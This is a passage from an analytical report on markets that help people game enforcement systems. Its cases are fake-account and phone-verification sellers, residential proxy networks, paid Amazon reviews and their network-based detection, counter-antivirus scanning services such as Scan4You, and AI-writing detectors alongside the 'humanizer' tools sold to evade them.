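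Listed prices did not rise appreciably. If buyers also had to pay for the suspended accounts, a working one cost ten times the listed price just after the suspensions and about twice the listed price two weeks later. Twitter had destroyed the merchants' stock, but they could still make more accounts and easily change the patterns that gave them away. Thomas and colleagues had warned that their detector was not meant to stay accurate once merchants could adapt, and they were working with Twitter to add detection at sign-up.

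The experiment is still a good argument for test purchases. Merchants have to sell to strangers, so each time one changes its software, the enforcer can buy a new sample and learn the new pattern. Even a small platform could afford this at about $500 a month. The merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 from Twitter accounts over the year, so the $5,000 from test purchases made little difference to them.

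### What an account costs

Prices also show how well each barrier works. In 2013, Twitter accounts with a confirmed email address cost $47 per thousand, compared with $30 for accounts without one. Sellers charged up to 150 times as much for Facebook and Gmail accounts that had passed a phone check, which Twitter did not yet require. Most platforms now send new users a code by text message, and sellers now offer phone numbers that can receive the codes.

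*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index that Cambridge researchers use to track this market across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but only $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The average was $0.08 for Meta and $0.10 for X. In 2013, sellers advertised phone verifications for $0.10 to $0.15 in bulk and $0.25 in smaller orders. The two sets of prices are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that phone verification has become more expensive to bypass. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post.

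Enforcers usually have to guess the cost of gaming (c in Hardt and colleagues' model), but the index gives them a market price for part of it. A spammer who expects to earn five cents from an account will not pay $4.93 to verify it, but may well pay a few cents.

The listed price can understate the cost, because some verifications fail. The Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts and succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider but more than 90% of the time with another. Someone who pays for every attempt spends, on average,

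cost per working account = price per attempt ÷ success rate.

At the American average of $0.26, that comes to $1.24 with the worse provider and at most $0.29 with the better one. Much of the gap comes from the type of number. Many platforms block virtual numbers, which businesses can rent by the thousand, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like an ordinary customer's. Enforcement has therefore raised the cost of cheap virtual numbers much more than that of SIM card numbers.

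The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. These government rules also apply to honest people, including those without suitable identification, and the prices do not measure the burden on them.

Demand also affects prices. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Their explanation is that people on Telegram and WhatsApp can see the country code of a phone number, so anyone trying to influence an election needs local numbers, while a Facebook account from any country will work.

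An enforcer that sees a price rise therefore cannot tell straight away whether its defences have improved or demand for verifications has grown. Sales figures would help, since stronger defences should reduce sales and stronger demand should increase them, but the index records the sellers' stock and not their sales. The effect of a new law with a known starting date is easier to assess, because prices in other countries provide a comparison. In April 2025 Britain passed a ban on SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards to produce such verifications, and the University of Cambridge says that the index can track the ban's effects. After Russia banned registering accounts for other people, sellers had withdrawn Russian numbers by September 2025, but those operating from Russia went on selling numbers from other countries.

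### Closing down the proxy networks

Enforcers have recently acted against the suppliers of home internet addresses. In January 2026 Google took legal action to seize internet domains that controlled the devices in IPIDEA, one of the world's largest residential proxy networks, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). TechRadar reports that more than 550 groups had used the network for purposes such as spying and stealing passwords.

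Many of IPIDEA's customers seem to have gone to a competitor, NetNut, which belongs to Alarum Technologies, a publicly traded Israeli company. Benjamin Brundage, whose firm Synthient tracks proxy services, said that NetNut "gained significant popularity" after the action against IPIDEA, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). In July the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut. Google, which worked with the FBI, estimated that the network had at least two million devices. In one week in June, Google had seen 316 groups of attackers using suspected NetNut connections. Alarum had earlier disputed the description of NetNut as a botnet, a network of hijacked devices.

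Proxy operators can also restock. Google (2026) says that when they lose their own devices, they buy capacity from competitors and resell it, as IPIDEA did, and concludes that enforcers need to target several connected networks at once. But reselling could help enforcers too. Google is confident that many popular proxy brands were selling NetNut's connections under their own names. A website that learned to recognise NetNut's addresses would have caught the customers of all those brands, much as one merchant's pattern on Twitter matched the accounts of nine others.

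However, the addresses belong to other people. NetNut's software ran on devices such as smart TVs and streaming boxes, and many owners did not know it was there. Google warns that such a household's own legitimate traffic can be flagged as suspicious or blocked. In the invented fraud score, the family would lose the advantage of a home address and might get a ratio as bad as the data centre's, without knowing why.

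### Five stars for a refund

Amazon shoppers use star ratings to judge quality, and products with better ratings and more reviews tend to appear higher in its search results. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) studied sellers who paid for ratings by recruiting real shoppers in private Facebook groups. A shopper bought the product, gave it five stars and got the money back, sometimes with a small commission. On an average day there were about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members and 568 review requests each.

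Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants picked out about 1,500 products from these groups, and the team tracked their ratings and sales on Amazon. For comparison, it also tracked 2,714 competing products that it had not seen in the groups. The products from the groups were already well rated. They averaged 4.4 stars when they first appeared there, slightly more than their competitors, perhaps because some of their sellers had bought reviews before.

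A fake review campaign raised a product's weekly average rating by about 0.11 stars in the first two weeks, compared with competitors. The gain then faded and was no longer statistically significant. New reviews per week rose by more than half and stayed well above their old level for over a month. Average sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20.

Many sellers also cut prices and bought adverts during a campaign, so the reviews may not have caused all of this. To separate the effects, He and colleagues used a coincidence of timing. In mid-March 2020, Amazon deleted an unusually large number of reviews. Seventy-four products had started recruiting reviewers around then, so their sellers tried to buy reviews but gained almost none. The remaining 1,307 products had recruited at other times.

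Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best-selling. Compared with the unlucky group, the other products' rank number ended up about 31% lower than it would otherwise have been. The paper reports the same gap as 45.5%, the amount by which the unlucky products' number was higher. Both groups had tried to buy reviews and made similar use of prices and adverts, so the difference is good evidence that the reviews themselves increase sales. However, the unlucky group is small, and its products were older and had lower ratings to begin with, which the researchers tried to correct for by matching similar products.

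Sales fell after the campaigns ended, although products kept their higher search rankings for at least two months. Campaigns ran for a median of six days and an average of 23.

He and colleagues found that bought reviews misled customers, although in theory they could make ratings more informative, for the same reason that optimisation can improve search results in Berman and Katona's model. If good products gain most from early attention, their sellers will buy the most reviews, and new products could use them to get started. But after sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, with the largest increase for the newest products. Some customers may have left one star to correct an inflated average rather than because the product was terrible, but the rating had misled them in that case too.

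Amazon caught many of the fake reviews, but too late. It eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had bought fake ones, compared with 23% on competing products. Half of the deletions came more than 53 days after the review was posted, when most campaigns were long over.

Closing the brokers has not worked well either. Facebook periodically deleted the groups during the study, but they soon reappeared. EcomCrew's *Amazon’s Claimed to Shut Down Fake Review Brokers But They Didn’t*, an undated post on a blog for online sellers, describes one broker that Amazon claimed to have shut down. The blog paid it $5 plus the price of the product, and a fake five-star review appeared within days. This was a single purchase, but it fits the results of the Twitter experiment. Since then, a Federal Trade Commission rule against buying and selling fake reviews took effect in the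 United States in October 2024, and the United Kingdom banned the practice in April 2025.

### Finding buyers through the reviewers they share

Fake reviews by real shoppers are hard to spot individually, because the shopper did buy the product and can write convincingly. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, therefore looked for the sellers who bought reviews. They built a network that links two products if the same person reviewed both. Products with purchased reviews formed tight clusters, because their sellers hired from the same limited group of people.

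The researchers trained a separate classifier on each type of evidence, using 80% of the products, and tested it on the rest. The table also shows a classifier that combined them all.

| Evidence | Overall accuracy | Review buyers it caught | Comparison products it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 82% | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 81% | 75% | 14% |
| Wording of reviews | 77% | 56% | 7% |
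| Images | 60% | 34% | 21% |
| Everything combined | 86% | 83% | 12% |

Detecting fake reviews through shared reviewers is only about one percentage point more accurate overall than using ratings and timing. A stronger reason to prefer this method is that it is harder to evade once sellers know about it. A reviewer can change suspicious wording in seconds for free, but changing who writes the reviews means finding more people.

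Sellers who buy reviews from the same pool of people will share many reviewers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 5,000 people write reviews for refunds and each seller hires 50 of them at random. Any two sellers will have 0.5 reviewers in common on average (50 × 50 ÷ 5,000), so a seller will share about 500 in total with 1,000 other sellers who buy reviews. If honest products each had 50 reviewers drawn at random from six million customers, one product would share only about 0.4 reviewers with 1,000 others. Real honest products share more than that, because people with similar tastes buy similar things, but still far fewer than the sellers who buy reviews. If the brokers recruited ten times as many people, a seller would still share about 50.

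New recruits are also a problem because platforms tend to be more suspicious of new reviewers. Sellers therefore look for people with a history of reviews, but a paid reviewer's history consists partly of other paid reviews, which are the trace platforms can detect. The Twitter merchants could remove their shared trace by changing their software, but a review broker would need many more experienced shoppers willing to write paid reviews.

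He and colleagues did not test this argument, because the sellers in their data had no particular reason to hide from such a detector. The researchers also acknowledge that a platform's own systems may already have used the trace. They showed that a platform can look for the clusters without a list of known buyers. An automatic method sorted 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups, and two groups with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. But the researchers identified suspected buyers with their own classifier, which also relied on shared reviewers, so this confirmation is weaker than it seems.

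Outsiders can use the trace too. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data to identify 92.2% of the reviewers whom they had independently seen recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews that their method found, 87 were for products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups. They estimate that in a 2023 collection of Amazon reviews, about one in eight five-star reviews with a verified purchase belongs to a structure that looks like coordinated recruitment. Some of those reviews may be genuine, because an honest customer can review a product whose seller also buys reviews.

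### Honest sellers in the wrong cluster

The last column of the table matters most to honest sellers. The classifier based on shared reviewers flagged 16% of the comparison products, and the combined one flagged 12%. Some of these products may have had bought reviews that the researchers did not see, so the true rates of false positives could be lower. But if the combined classifier's rate were 12%, and 5% of the products on a marketplace had bought reviews, it would flag about 42 products with bought reviews and 114 without them in every 1,000, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged products would belong to honest sellers. A classifier that used only the wording of reviews would flag fewer honest sellers' products, but it would miss nearly half of the products with bought reviews.

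If sellers cannot easily remove a trace, they can also use it against a competitor by putting it on the competitor's products. If Amazon banned every product in a suspicious cluster, a seller could get a competitor's product banned by buying five-star reviews for it. At $33 each, the average price in the first study, 30 reviews would cost about $1,000, a low price for removing a competitor.

He and colleagues therefore suggest lowering a suspected product in search results enough to cancel the benefit of the fake reviews. A framed competitor would then lose roughly what the reviews had given it, so framing it would achieve little. A wrongly suspected product that had never received a fake review would still lose sales, though, and its seller would struggle to find out why.

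## Services that tell malware authors whether they will be detected

Antivirus software decides whether a file is malicious, ideally before it does any damage. The simplest method compares the file with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Signatures miss anything new, so products also look for features that malware tends to have, and check web addresses against lists of malicious sites. The antivirus company is the enforcer, and these features are its proxies for harm. Like the makers of fraud scores, it keeps its rule secret. But its product runs on customers' computers, so anyone can buy a copy, test a file and see whether it is detected.

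Malware authors have a strong reason to check whether antivirus products will detect a file before releasing it. Once the file spreads, antivirus companies can get a copy and write a signature that protects all their customers. An author who checks first can keep changing the file until few products detect it.

Victims use many different antivirus products, so a malware author needs dozens of verdicts. *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You*, by the antivirus company Trend Micro, mentions that a testing service may have to maintain around 100 virtual machines (simulated computers) with different products installed. Intermediaries do this work for a fee. They run the products themselves and report the verdicts, whereas a tax accountant has to infer the enforcement rule by pooling clients' experiences.

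### Free verdicts and private ones

Google's VirusTotal, the best-known service, is legal. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, anyone can upload a file, free for non-commercial use, and the service checks it with more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklists. Developers of harmless programs can also use it to find out which products flag their programs by mistake, which helps them get the errors corrected.

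Antivirus companies supply VirusTotal's verdicts and get new malware samples in return, as Infosecurity Magazine's *VirusTotal Changes T&Cs to Stop Abuses* explains. VirusTotal's *Historic Privacy Policy* (2022), since replaced, promised each company the files that its own product had missed and at least one other had caught. Some security firms took the antivirus results without contributing anything, so VirusTotal (2016) began requiring firms to contribute their own scanner to receive the results.

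Scan4You, which ran from 2009 to 2017, let criminals check whether antivirus products would detect their malware. It tested a file against more than 35 products for $0.15, or sold 100,000 scans a month for $30. Its website promised that "no reports will be send to developers of this anti-virus system". VirusTotal offered similar checks for free, so Scan4You's customers were mostly paying for secrecy. A test on Scan4You, like the fraud-score checks that buyers of fake accounts run in advance, was supposed to leave the enforcer with no record of the attempt.

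Honest users sometimes need secrecy too, for example when a company wants to examine a suspicious document that contains confidential information. VirusTotal sells a service for them, and says in *Private Scanning* that it does not share these files with anyone outside the customer's organisation and usually deletes them after 24 hours. The service leaves out the antivirus verdicts but provides other evidence, including a report from a sandbox, a controlled environment that runs a program and records what it does. An honest company can usually judge a file from that evidence, but a malware author wants the verdicts. The restriction is not perfect, since a sandbox report also gives a malware author some idea of how suspicious a file looks.

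### The Scan4You prosecution and the AVCheck seizure

Scan4You went offline in May 2017, after its two operators, Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs, were arrested in Latvia and extradited to the United States. Martisevs, who handled advertising and technical support, pleaded guilty. He agreed to a statement that the service had thousands of users and scanned millions of malicious files, according to The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S.*

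Bondars, the technical partner, went to trial, and in May 2018 a jury convicted him of two counts of conspiracy and one of computer intrusion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Jury Convicts Cyber-Criminal of Operating Counter Antivirus Service*). His customers had carried out the attacks, but the law also holds people who help with a crime responsible for it. The judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison and found a loss of $20.5 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*.

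One customer used Scan4You to test malware that later stole about 40 million card numbers from an American retailer's stores. The retailer spent about $292 million as a result. The details match the 2013 breach at Target, according to The Daily Beast, which reports that the hackers submitted versions of their code four times in the two weeks before the attack. Those tests would have cost 60 cents at the single-scan price. Another customer developed Citadel, malware that infected over 11 million computers and caused more than $500 million in fraud losses. Citadel's developer built Scan4You's tests into the toolkit.

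Trend Micro estimates that Scan4You earned about $15,000 a month in 2013, and thinks this may later have doubled or tripled. Even at $45,000 a month throughout its operation, it would have earned only about $4 million, roughly a five-thousandth of the loss the court found. That loss does not measure how much harm the testing added, because some customers would presumably have attacked without it, using malware that more products detected.

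Trend Micro expected Scan4You's users to move to VirusCheckMate, the only major competitor still online. *Operators of Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Convicted* reports no significant growth there after May 2017 and concludes that most Scan4You users stopped using public services of this kind. This looks like a better result than Twitter got against the sellers of fake accounts, who resumed business within two weeks. But Trend Micro could count only checks of web addresses, not of files. Some experienced gangs had already built private testing systems, and former customers could have done the same without Trend Micro noticing.

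Such services were still operating in 2025. On 27 May, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck, which ITPro's *AVCheck cyber crime service snared in police takedown* calls one of the largest services of its kind used by criminals worldwide. They took four domains and a server. France, Germany, Denmark, Portugal and Ukraine also took part, according to The Hacker News (2025). CyberScoop (2025) describes two of the other sites as related services for crypting, which means using software to make malware harder to detect. Criminals could therefore buy both crypting and detection tests from connected suppliers.

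The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* says that investigators made undercover purchases to confirm the sites' purpose, and linked email addresses and other data to known ransomware groups. The announcement does not give the number of users or name a defendant, so AVCheck's size and effects are much less well documented than Scan4You's.

### Drafts in public view

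Some malware authors tested their work on free public services instead of paying for private ones. *Needles in a Haystack* (Graziano, Canali and colleagues, 2015) searched the records of Anubis, one such sandbox, for people who had submitted their own unfinished malware. The team started with 32 million submissions from 2006 to 2013. Removing bulk uploads from companies and researchers, and files that Symantec or VirusTotal had already seen elsewhere, left about 122,000. Among these, the team found 5,972 groups of very similar files that had arrived within days of each other, as successive drafts would.

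An expert labelled 157 of these groups by hand, and the researchers used them to train a classifier. It marked 3,038 groups as likely development, an average of fewer than two a day, which is few enough for analysts to check. The researchers inspected 20 of these at random and found no mistakes. Some drafts also revealed information beyond their code. For example, one program contacted the machine its author had used to submit it, which could have helped investigators find the author.

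Symantec's antivirus software later detected 228 of the files on its customers' computers, on average 135 days after someone had submitted them to Anubis. Some reached more than 1,000 computers. Symantec's records covered only a sample of computers, so some files may have spread earlier. The researchers were looking back at old data, so nobody had used the submissions as an early warning.

"Needles in a Haystack" also reported that Anubis, a public malware-analysis service, had received files from 12 well-known hacking campaigns before the campaigns became public. Regin, a spying tool, was submitted 44 months before it became public. This is weaker evidence that malware authors were testing their files, because the files were already in circulation and several came from American universities, perhaps through automatic monitoring. Cisco Talos, a security research group, later cautioned that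 companies usually detect such files within hours but fail to connect them with the right campaign.

A larger study, *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2016), looked for malware developers on VirusTotal itself. It processed 153 million submissions over 102 days from October 2015. The system first used basic information such as file names and submission times to pick out suspicious submitters, then analysed the files. It identified 1,623 submitters in 83 countries who appeared to be developing malware, with 13,855 files between them. The researchers checked 406 cases and judged two to be false positives.

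Submitting successive drafts of malware does not prove criminal intent. One of the most active submitters, who used 13 accounts at a university in Singapore, was a security tester who studied the weaknesses of antivirus products and published the results at a conference.

The study suggests that public testing worked well for malware authors. In 99 sequences of similar files, fewer antivirus products detected a later version than an earlier one. The number fell to zero in 45 of these sequences, and in 26 of those it did so within about half an hour.

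Antivirus companies learned much more slowly. When the 13,855 files first arrived, 64% went undetected by every product. The researchers examined 890 of these and concluded that all were malicious, mostly because they resembled known malware. They rescanned 198 of the 890 over about three weeks, and antivirus products began to detect only two. A rule like the one in VirusTotal's 2022 policy, which sent companies the files that a competitor had caught, would not have helped because no competitor had caught these.

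### What sharing changes

Of the trades in this report, VirusTotal and Scan4You come closest to a controlled comparison. Both scanned a customer's file with dozens of antivirus products and reported the results, and they differed mainly in whether the antivirus companies saw the file.

| Service | Customer gets antivirus verdicts | Antivirus companies can see what the customer tests |
|---|---|---|
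| VirusTotal, standard | Yes | Yes |
| VirusTotal, private scanning | No | No |
| Scan4You, files | Yes | Usually not |
| Scan4You, web addresses | Yes | Yes, at Trend Micro |

In an invented example, 30 of every 100 new malicious files would get past a product if nobody tested them, and testing raises this to 80. If the tests are secret, the product misses 50 more files. If the company sees the tests, it can catch some of the 80 files before their release, but it has to catch 50 of them, or 62.5%, just to undo the effect of the testing. At the roughly 1% rate in Huang and colleagues' second scan, it would catch about one.

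Sharing files is still better for the enforcer than secrecy, because the enforcer gains from any file it catches and can also learn about files it hasn't received yet. Huang and colleagues traced a family of apps with fake bank log-in screens through several submitters and watched it add new banks as targets. But the companies gained little from most of the files until somebody searched for the pattern.

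The last row of the table exists because Scan4You did not fully keep its promise. In April 2012 it began letting customers check whether Trend Micro was blocking their web addresses, by sending each query to Trend Micro's own servers. That summer, Trend Micro noticed that someone in Latvia was checking the addresses of malicious pages minutes before attackers used them. It logged these checks for five years and shared findings with the FBI. Malware authors usually tested an address just before starting a campaign, and Trend Micro says that in many cases it blocked the address before they could use it, so testing an address could get it blocked even after it passed.

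Scan4You provides the best evidence about the effect of sharing, because the same service and customers were involved in both the address checks and the file tests. Trend Micro could see the address checks, which helped it protect people. Scan4You usually hid the file tests from Trend Micro, and these mainly helped malware authors. However, Trend Micro is describing its own success and does not say how many addresses it blocked in time. Addresses are also easier to act on than files, since a company can block an address without working out what it does.

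Trend Micro had another advantage over the researchers who studied public services. Anubis's 32 million submissions came mostly from researchers and companies, and only a tiny fraction were drafts of malware. Scan4You's promise had attracted people with something to hide, so a query from Scan4You was strong evidence against the address being checked, and a trace that its users shared. VirusCheckMate also sent its users' address checks to antivirus companies, but it warned the users.

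Comparing VirusTotal with Scan4You cannot show how much harm secrecy causes, because their customers were so different. Most VirusTotal users are honest. The criminals who tested drafts there may have been careless or inexperienced, while those who paid Scan4You included professionals who would have been dangerous without it. VirusTotal's sharing of samples adds to this difference by driving careful criminals elsewhere. Graziano and colleagues expected that publishing their method might drive more of them away. An antivirus company that watches a public service may therefore learn most about the least dangerous malware authors.

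## AI-writing detectors and the tools that rewrite text to pass them

Students can now pay to have an essay checked before they submit it, much as malware authors paid to have a file checked before they released it. Many universities run coursework through software that estimates whether AI wrote it, and the vendors license this software only to institutions. *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) reports that sellers on e-commerce sites will nevertheless run a student's draft through it for a few dollars. Some students edit and recheck the same essay until the score looks safe.

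Like Scan4You, the sellers often promise secrecy, saying that the system will not keep the draft. If it does, the university's own check will match the final essay to the stored draft and report plagiarism, even if the student wrote every word. Comments from unhappy buyers suggest that this has happened.

### What a detector measures

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes the simplest method. That 2026 paper explains that it relies on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which gives a probability to every word that could come next. The detector calculates

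score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n,

where each p is the probability the model gave to a word that the text actually uses. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so a high score points to AI. The method can misfire on anything a model finds easy to predict. Moorhouse and Jia mention that a detector flagged the US Declaration of Independence, perhaps because language models see it so often in training.

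The leading commercial detectors learn from large collections of human and AI text. Pangram, for example, is trained on human texts paired with closely matching AI texts so that it learns differences in style rather than subject.

Either way, the proxy is the wording. A teacher usually cares about whether the student did the thinking, and wording reveals that only indirectly.

Most detectors produce a score s and flag the text if s reaches a cut-off τ. That creates two error rates:

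false positive rate = Pr(s ≥ τ, if a person wrote the text)

miss rate = Pr(s < τ, if AI wrote the text)

Raising the cut-off τ reduces false accusations but lets more AI-written text through. Jabarian and Imas (2025) note in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that vendors do not disclose their cut-offs. They suggest that an institution first decide how many false accusations it will tolerate, such as one in 200 human-written texts, and then set τ to stay within that limit. They recommend a strict limit for education.

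### How many flagged students are innocent?

Suppose a class hands in 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100 and students wrote 900. A detector catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of the student essays. It therefore flags 90 AI essays and 9 student essays, so about 9% of the flagged students are innocent. The first row of the table shows this case, and each later row changes one thing.

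| Change | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| False positive rate is 4% | 90 | 36 | 29% |
| AI wrote only 20 essays | 18 | 10 | 35% |
| Half the AI essays go through a rewriting tool, and the detector catches 4% of those | 47 | 9 | 16% |

In the last row, the detector flags honest students no more often than before, but a flag is weaker evidence because the detector catches fewer guilty students.

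Students also face the detector many times. With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, someone who writes 40 essays during a degree has a 33% chance of at least one false flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found the same effect among applicants who submit several essays. The detectors GPTZero and Pangram rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT as AI, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers lowered the required confidence and counted "mixed" verdicts (part human, part AI).

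### Tests on undisguised text

The best detectors now make far fewer false accusations than in these examples. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on 495 passages that 99 established authors had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. Zero errors in 495 passages is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, or five honest students in the class above. The rate may also be different for students, who may not write like established authors.

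Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages from simple prompts, and no detector missed more than two. When it prompted the models to write less generically, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%.

AI-rewritten scientific abstracts are harder to detect. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of AI models rewrite abstracts that predate ChatGPT. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed between 26% and 45% of the AI versions, depending on the field.

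AI companies keep changing their models, which can make detectors less accurate. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors on each company's older models and set them to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. Most still worked on the company's next model, but the detector for Meta's models caught more than 99% of abstracts by one version and 3.8% of those by the next, Muse-Glimmer.

An institution could run a separate detector for each model, but 23 such detectors together falsely flagged 12% of human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models falsely flagged about 1% but missed a third of the abstracts written by Muse-Glimmer.

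Conferences already reject papers on such evidence. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened one track with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. If Pangram wrongly flags one human-written text in 5,000, the expected number of entirely human papers among them is well below one. But that rate was measured on abstracts that predate chatbots, and it doesn't cover papers that people wrote themselves and had AI tidy.

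### The rewriting trade

Tools that rewrite AI text to read as human, often called "humanizers", cost students about $10 to $20 a month, according to the Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026). Sellers promote them on TikTok and YouTube, some with unlabelled adverts. Surveys cited in The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) suggest that about two-thirds of American students regularly use AI for schoolwork, so sellers have many potential customers.

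The market for these tools extends well beyond students. A public leaderboard compares them every month on application essays, business emails and marketing copy, and one recent test text was a cover letter template. Pangram (2025) lists 20 rewriting tools, including some from Ahrefs and Surfer SEO, which sell search engine optimisation services to website owners.

Some firms sell both AI-writing detection and tools for evading it. Grammarly offers professors a tool that checks a document's history for AI misconduct, and offers students one that humanises text. Rest of World found that two Chinese detection platforms, Chongqing VIP and PaperPass, also sold services to reduce a text's AI score. FICO has a similar conflict when it sells advice on its own credit score, but it does not gain a customer by scoring someone wrongly, as a firm that sells both detection and rewriting might. Rest of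 World's reporting does not show that either Chinese platform flags honest work on purpose.

Buyers cannot easily tell which tools work. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined the leaderboard's October results for 11 commercial tools and seven commercial detectors. The detectors' average estimate of the chance that a person had written the text was 13% for one tool and 96% for another.

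The tools also damage the text. Wang and colleagues checked 20 documents per tool for numbers, names and quoted phrases, and each tool changed or dropped at least one of these in 35% to 65% of its documents. Most changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were only sample wording. Excluding quoted phrases, 10 of the 11 tools still altered a name or number in at least a fifth of documents. One Chinese student told Rest of World that an AI-assisted service had changed the word "semiconductor" in her paper to "0.5 conductor".

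### Does rewriting leave a trace?

The best-documented test of rewriting is in Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, used Gemini 3 Flash to write three new versions of each, and ran all the texts through one commercial rewriting tool. The table compares their results for the older abstracts with those of the other recent tests.

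| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts caught | AI texts caught after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 495 human passages | Pangram | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 99% | Not tested |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | Over 99% | Not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno, 5,000 human abstracts | Pangram | 0.02% | 55–74% | Not tested |
| Karr and colleagues, 306 human abstracts | Pangram | 0% | 81% | 2% |
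| | GPTZero | 0% | 56% | 4% |

The middle column varies partly because Epoch AI's models wrote from scratch, while the models in the other two tests mostly reworked human text. Pangram caught 97% of the new abstracts that Gemini wrote from the article alone. The table leaves out Turnitin, which many universities use.

Results from a year earlier were very different. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching AI ones, and found that Pangram still caught nearly all the AI text after a rewriting tool had processed it, while GPTZero missed about half. Pangram reported catching 90% to 100% of the text from each of the 20 tools on its list, including about 90% from the brand that Karr and colleagues later used.

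These findings may all be right. Pangram tested its own product on its own sample, and Karr and colleagues tested one tool on one kind of writing. A year is also long enough for a toolmaker to adapt. On 1 September 2025 a seller admitted on AppSumo's *Humanize AI* (2025) page that its product did not get past Turnitin. The seller had promised a new version because many detectors had recently been updated.

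Turnitin had announced one of those updates five days earlier. Turnitin (2025) said its software could now detect text modified by a humanizer, at first only in English, according to News in the Channel's *Turnitin now includes AI Bypasser Detection*. Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) reports that Turnitin added detection of AI paraphrasing in July 2024 and in May 2025 launched Clarity, a controlled writing environment for students. Such environments shift attention from the text to how the student produced it. Sellers already market "autotypers", which make a document look as though someone typed it gradually.

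Rewriting tools leave a shared trace, at least for a while. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), a study for Pangram, examined 19 tools and trained a detector on their output. The detector recognised that output with few false positives. In Karr and colleagues' data, rewritten abstracts were longer on average and used a narrower range of words. Pangram also looks for odd synonyms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence".

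Pangram warns that people writing in a second language also choose odd synonyms, as rewriting tools do. It says it has built stricter models that catch rewritten text almost perfectly, but does not release them because they flag more human writing. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off with Jev, a general-purpose AI model that they asked who had written a text. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of human-written government texts, Jev caught 57% of rewritten ones, while four established detectors caught between 5% and 20%. At its ordinary cut-off of 0.5, Jev labelled 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

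### Customers who wrote their own work

In 2025, several Chinese universities set limits of 15% to 40% on how much of a final thesis their detectors could attribute to AI. Yanzi, a business student, told Rest of World that she had written her thesis herself, but a check by CNKI, a leading detector supplier, flagged more than 30% of it. She rewrote it line by line, failed again and, four days before the deadline, paid 16 yuan (about $2) for a rewriting tool. Xiaobing, who studied German literature, had used chatbots only to polish a few paragraphs, but a detector flagged half her thesis. She eventually cut her score by more than 20% with a trivial edit that had nothing to do with who wrote it.

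Demand from students who fear being falsely accused of using AI is large enough to attract advertisers. In November 2026 Colorado State University's student newspaper carried sponsored content titled *How to Make Sure Your Own Writing Doesn’t Get Flagged as AI*. Texas A&M University Writing Center's *Protecting Against Accusations of Inappropriate AI Use* offers students free advice. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports on professional writers who say editors used a detector and then falsely accused them.

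Nobody seems to have counted these customers. The Oman Observer's article says that honest students are "often" willing to pay for premium tools but gives no figure, and Moorhouse and Jia say that even the size of the market is hard to know. The number could be large, because honest students usually outnumber the others. Suppose that in the class of 1,000, half of the 100 students who used AI buy a rewriting tool, but only one in 20 of the 900 honest students does. The tool then has 50 dishonest customers and 45 honest ones.

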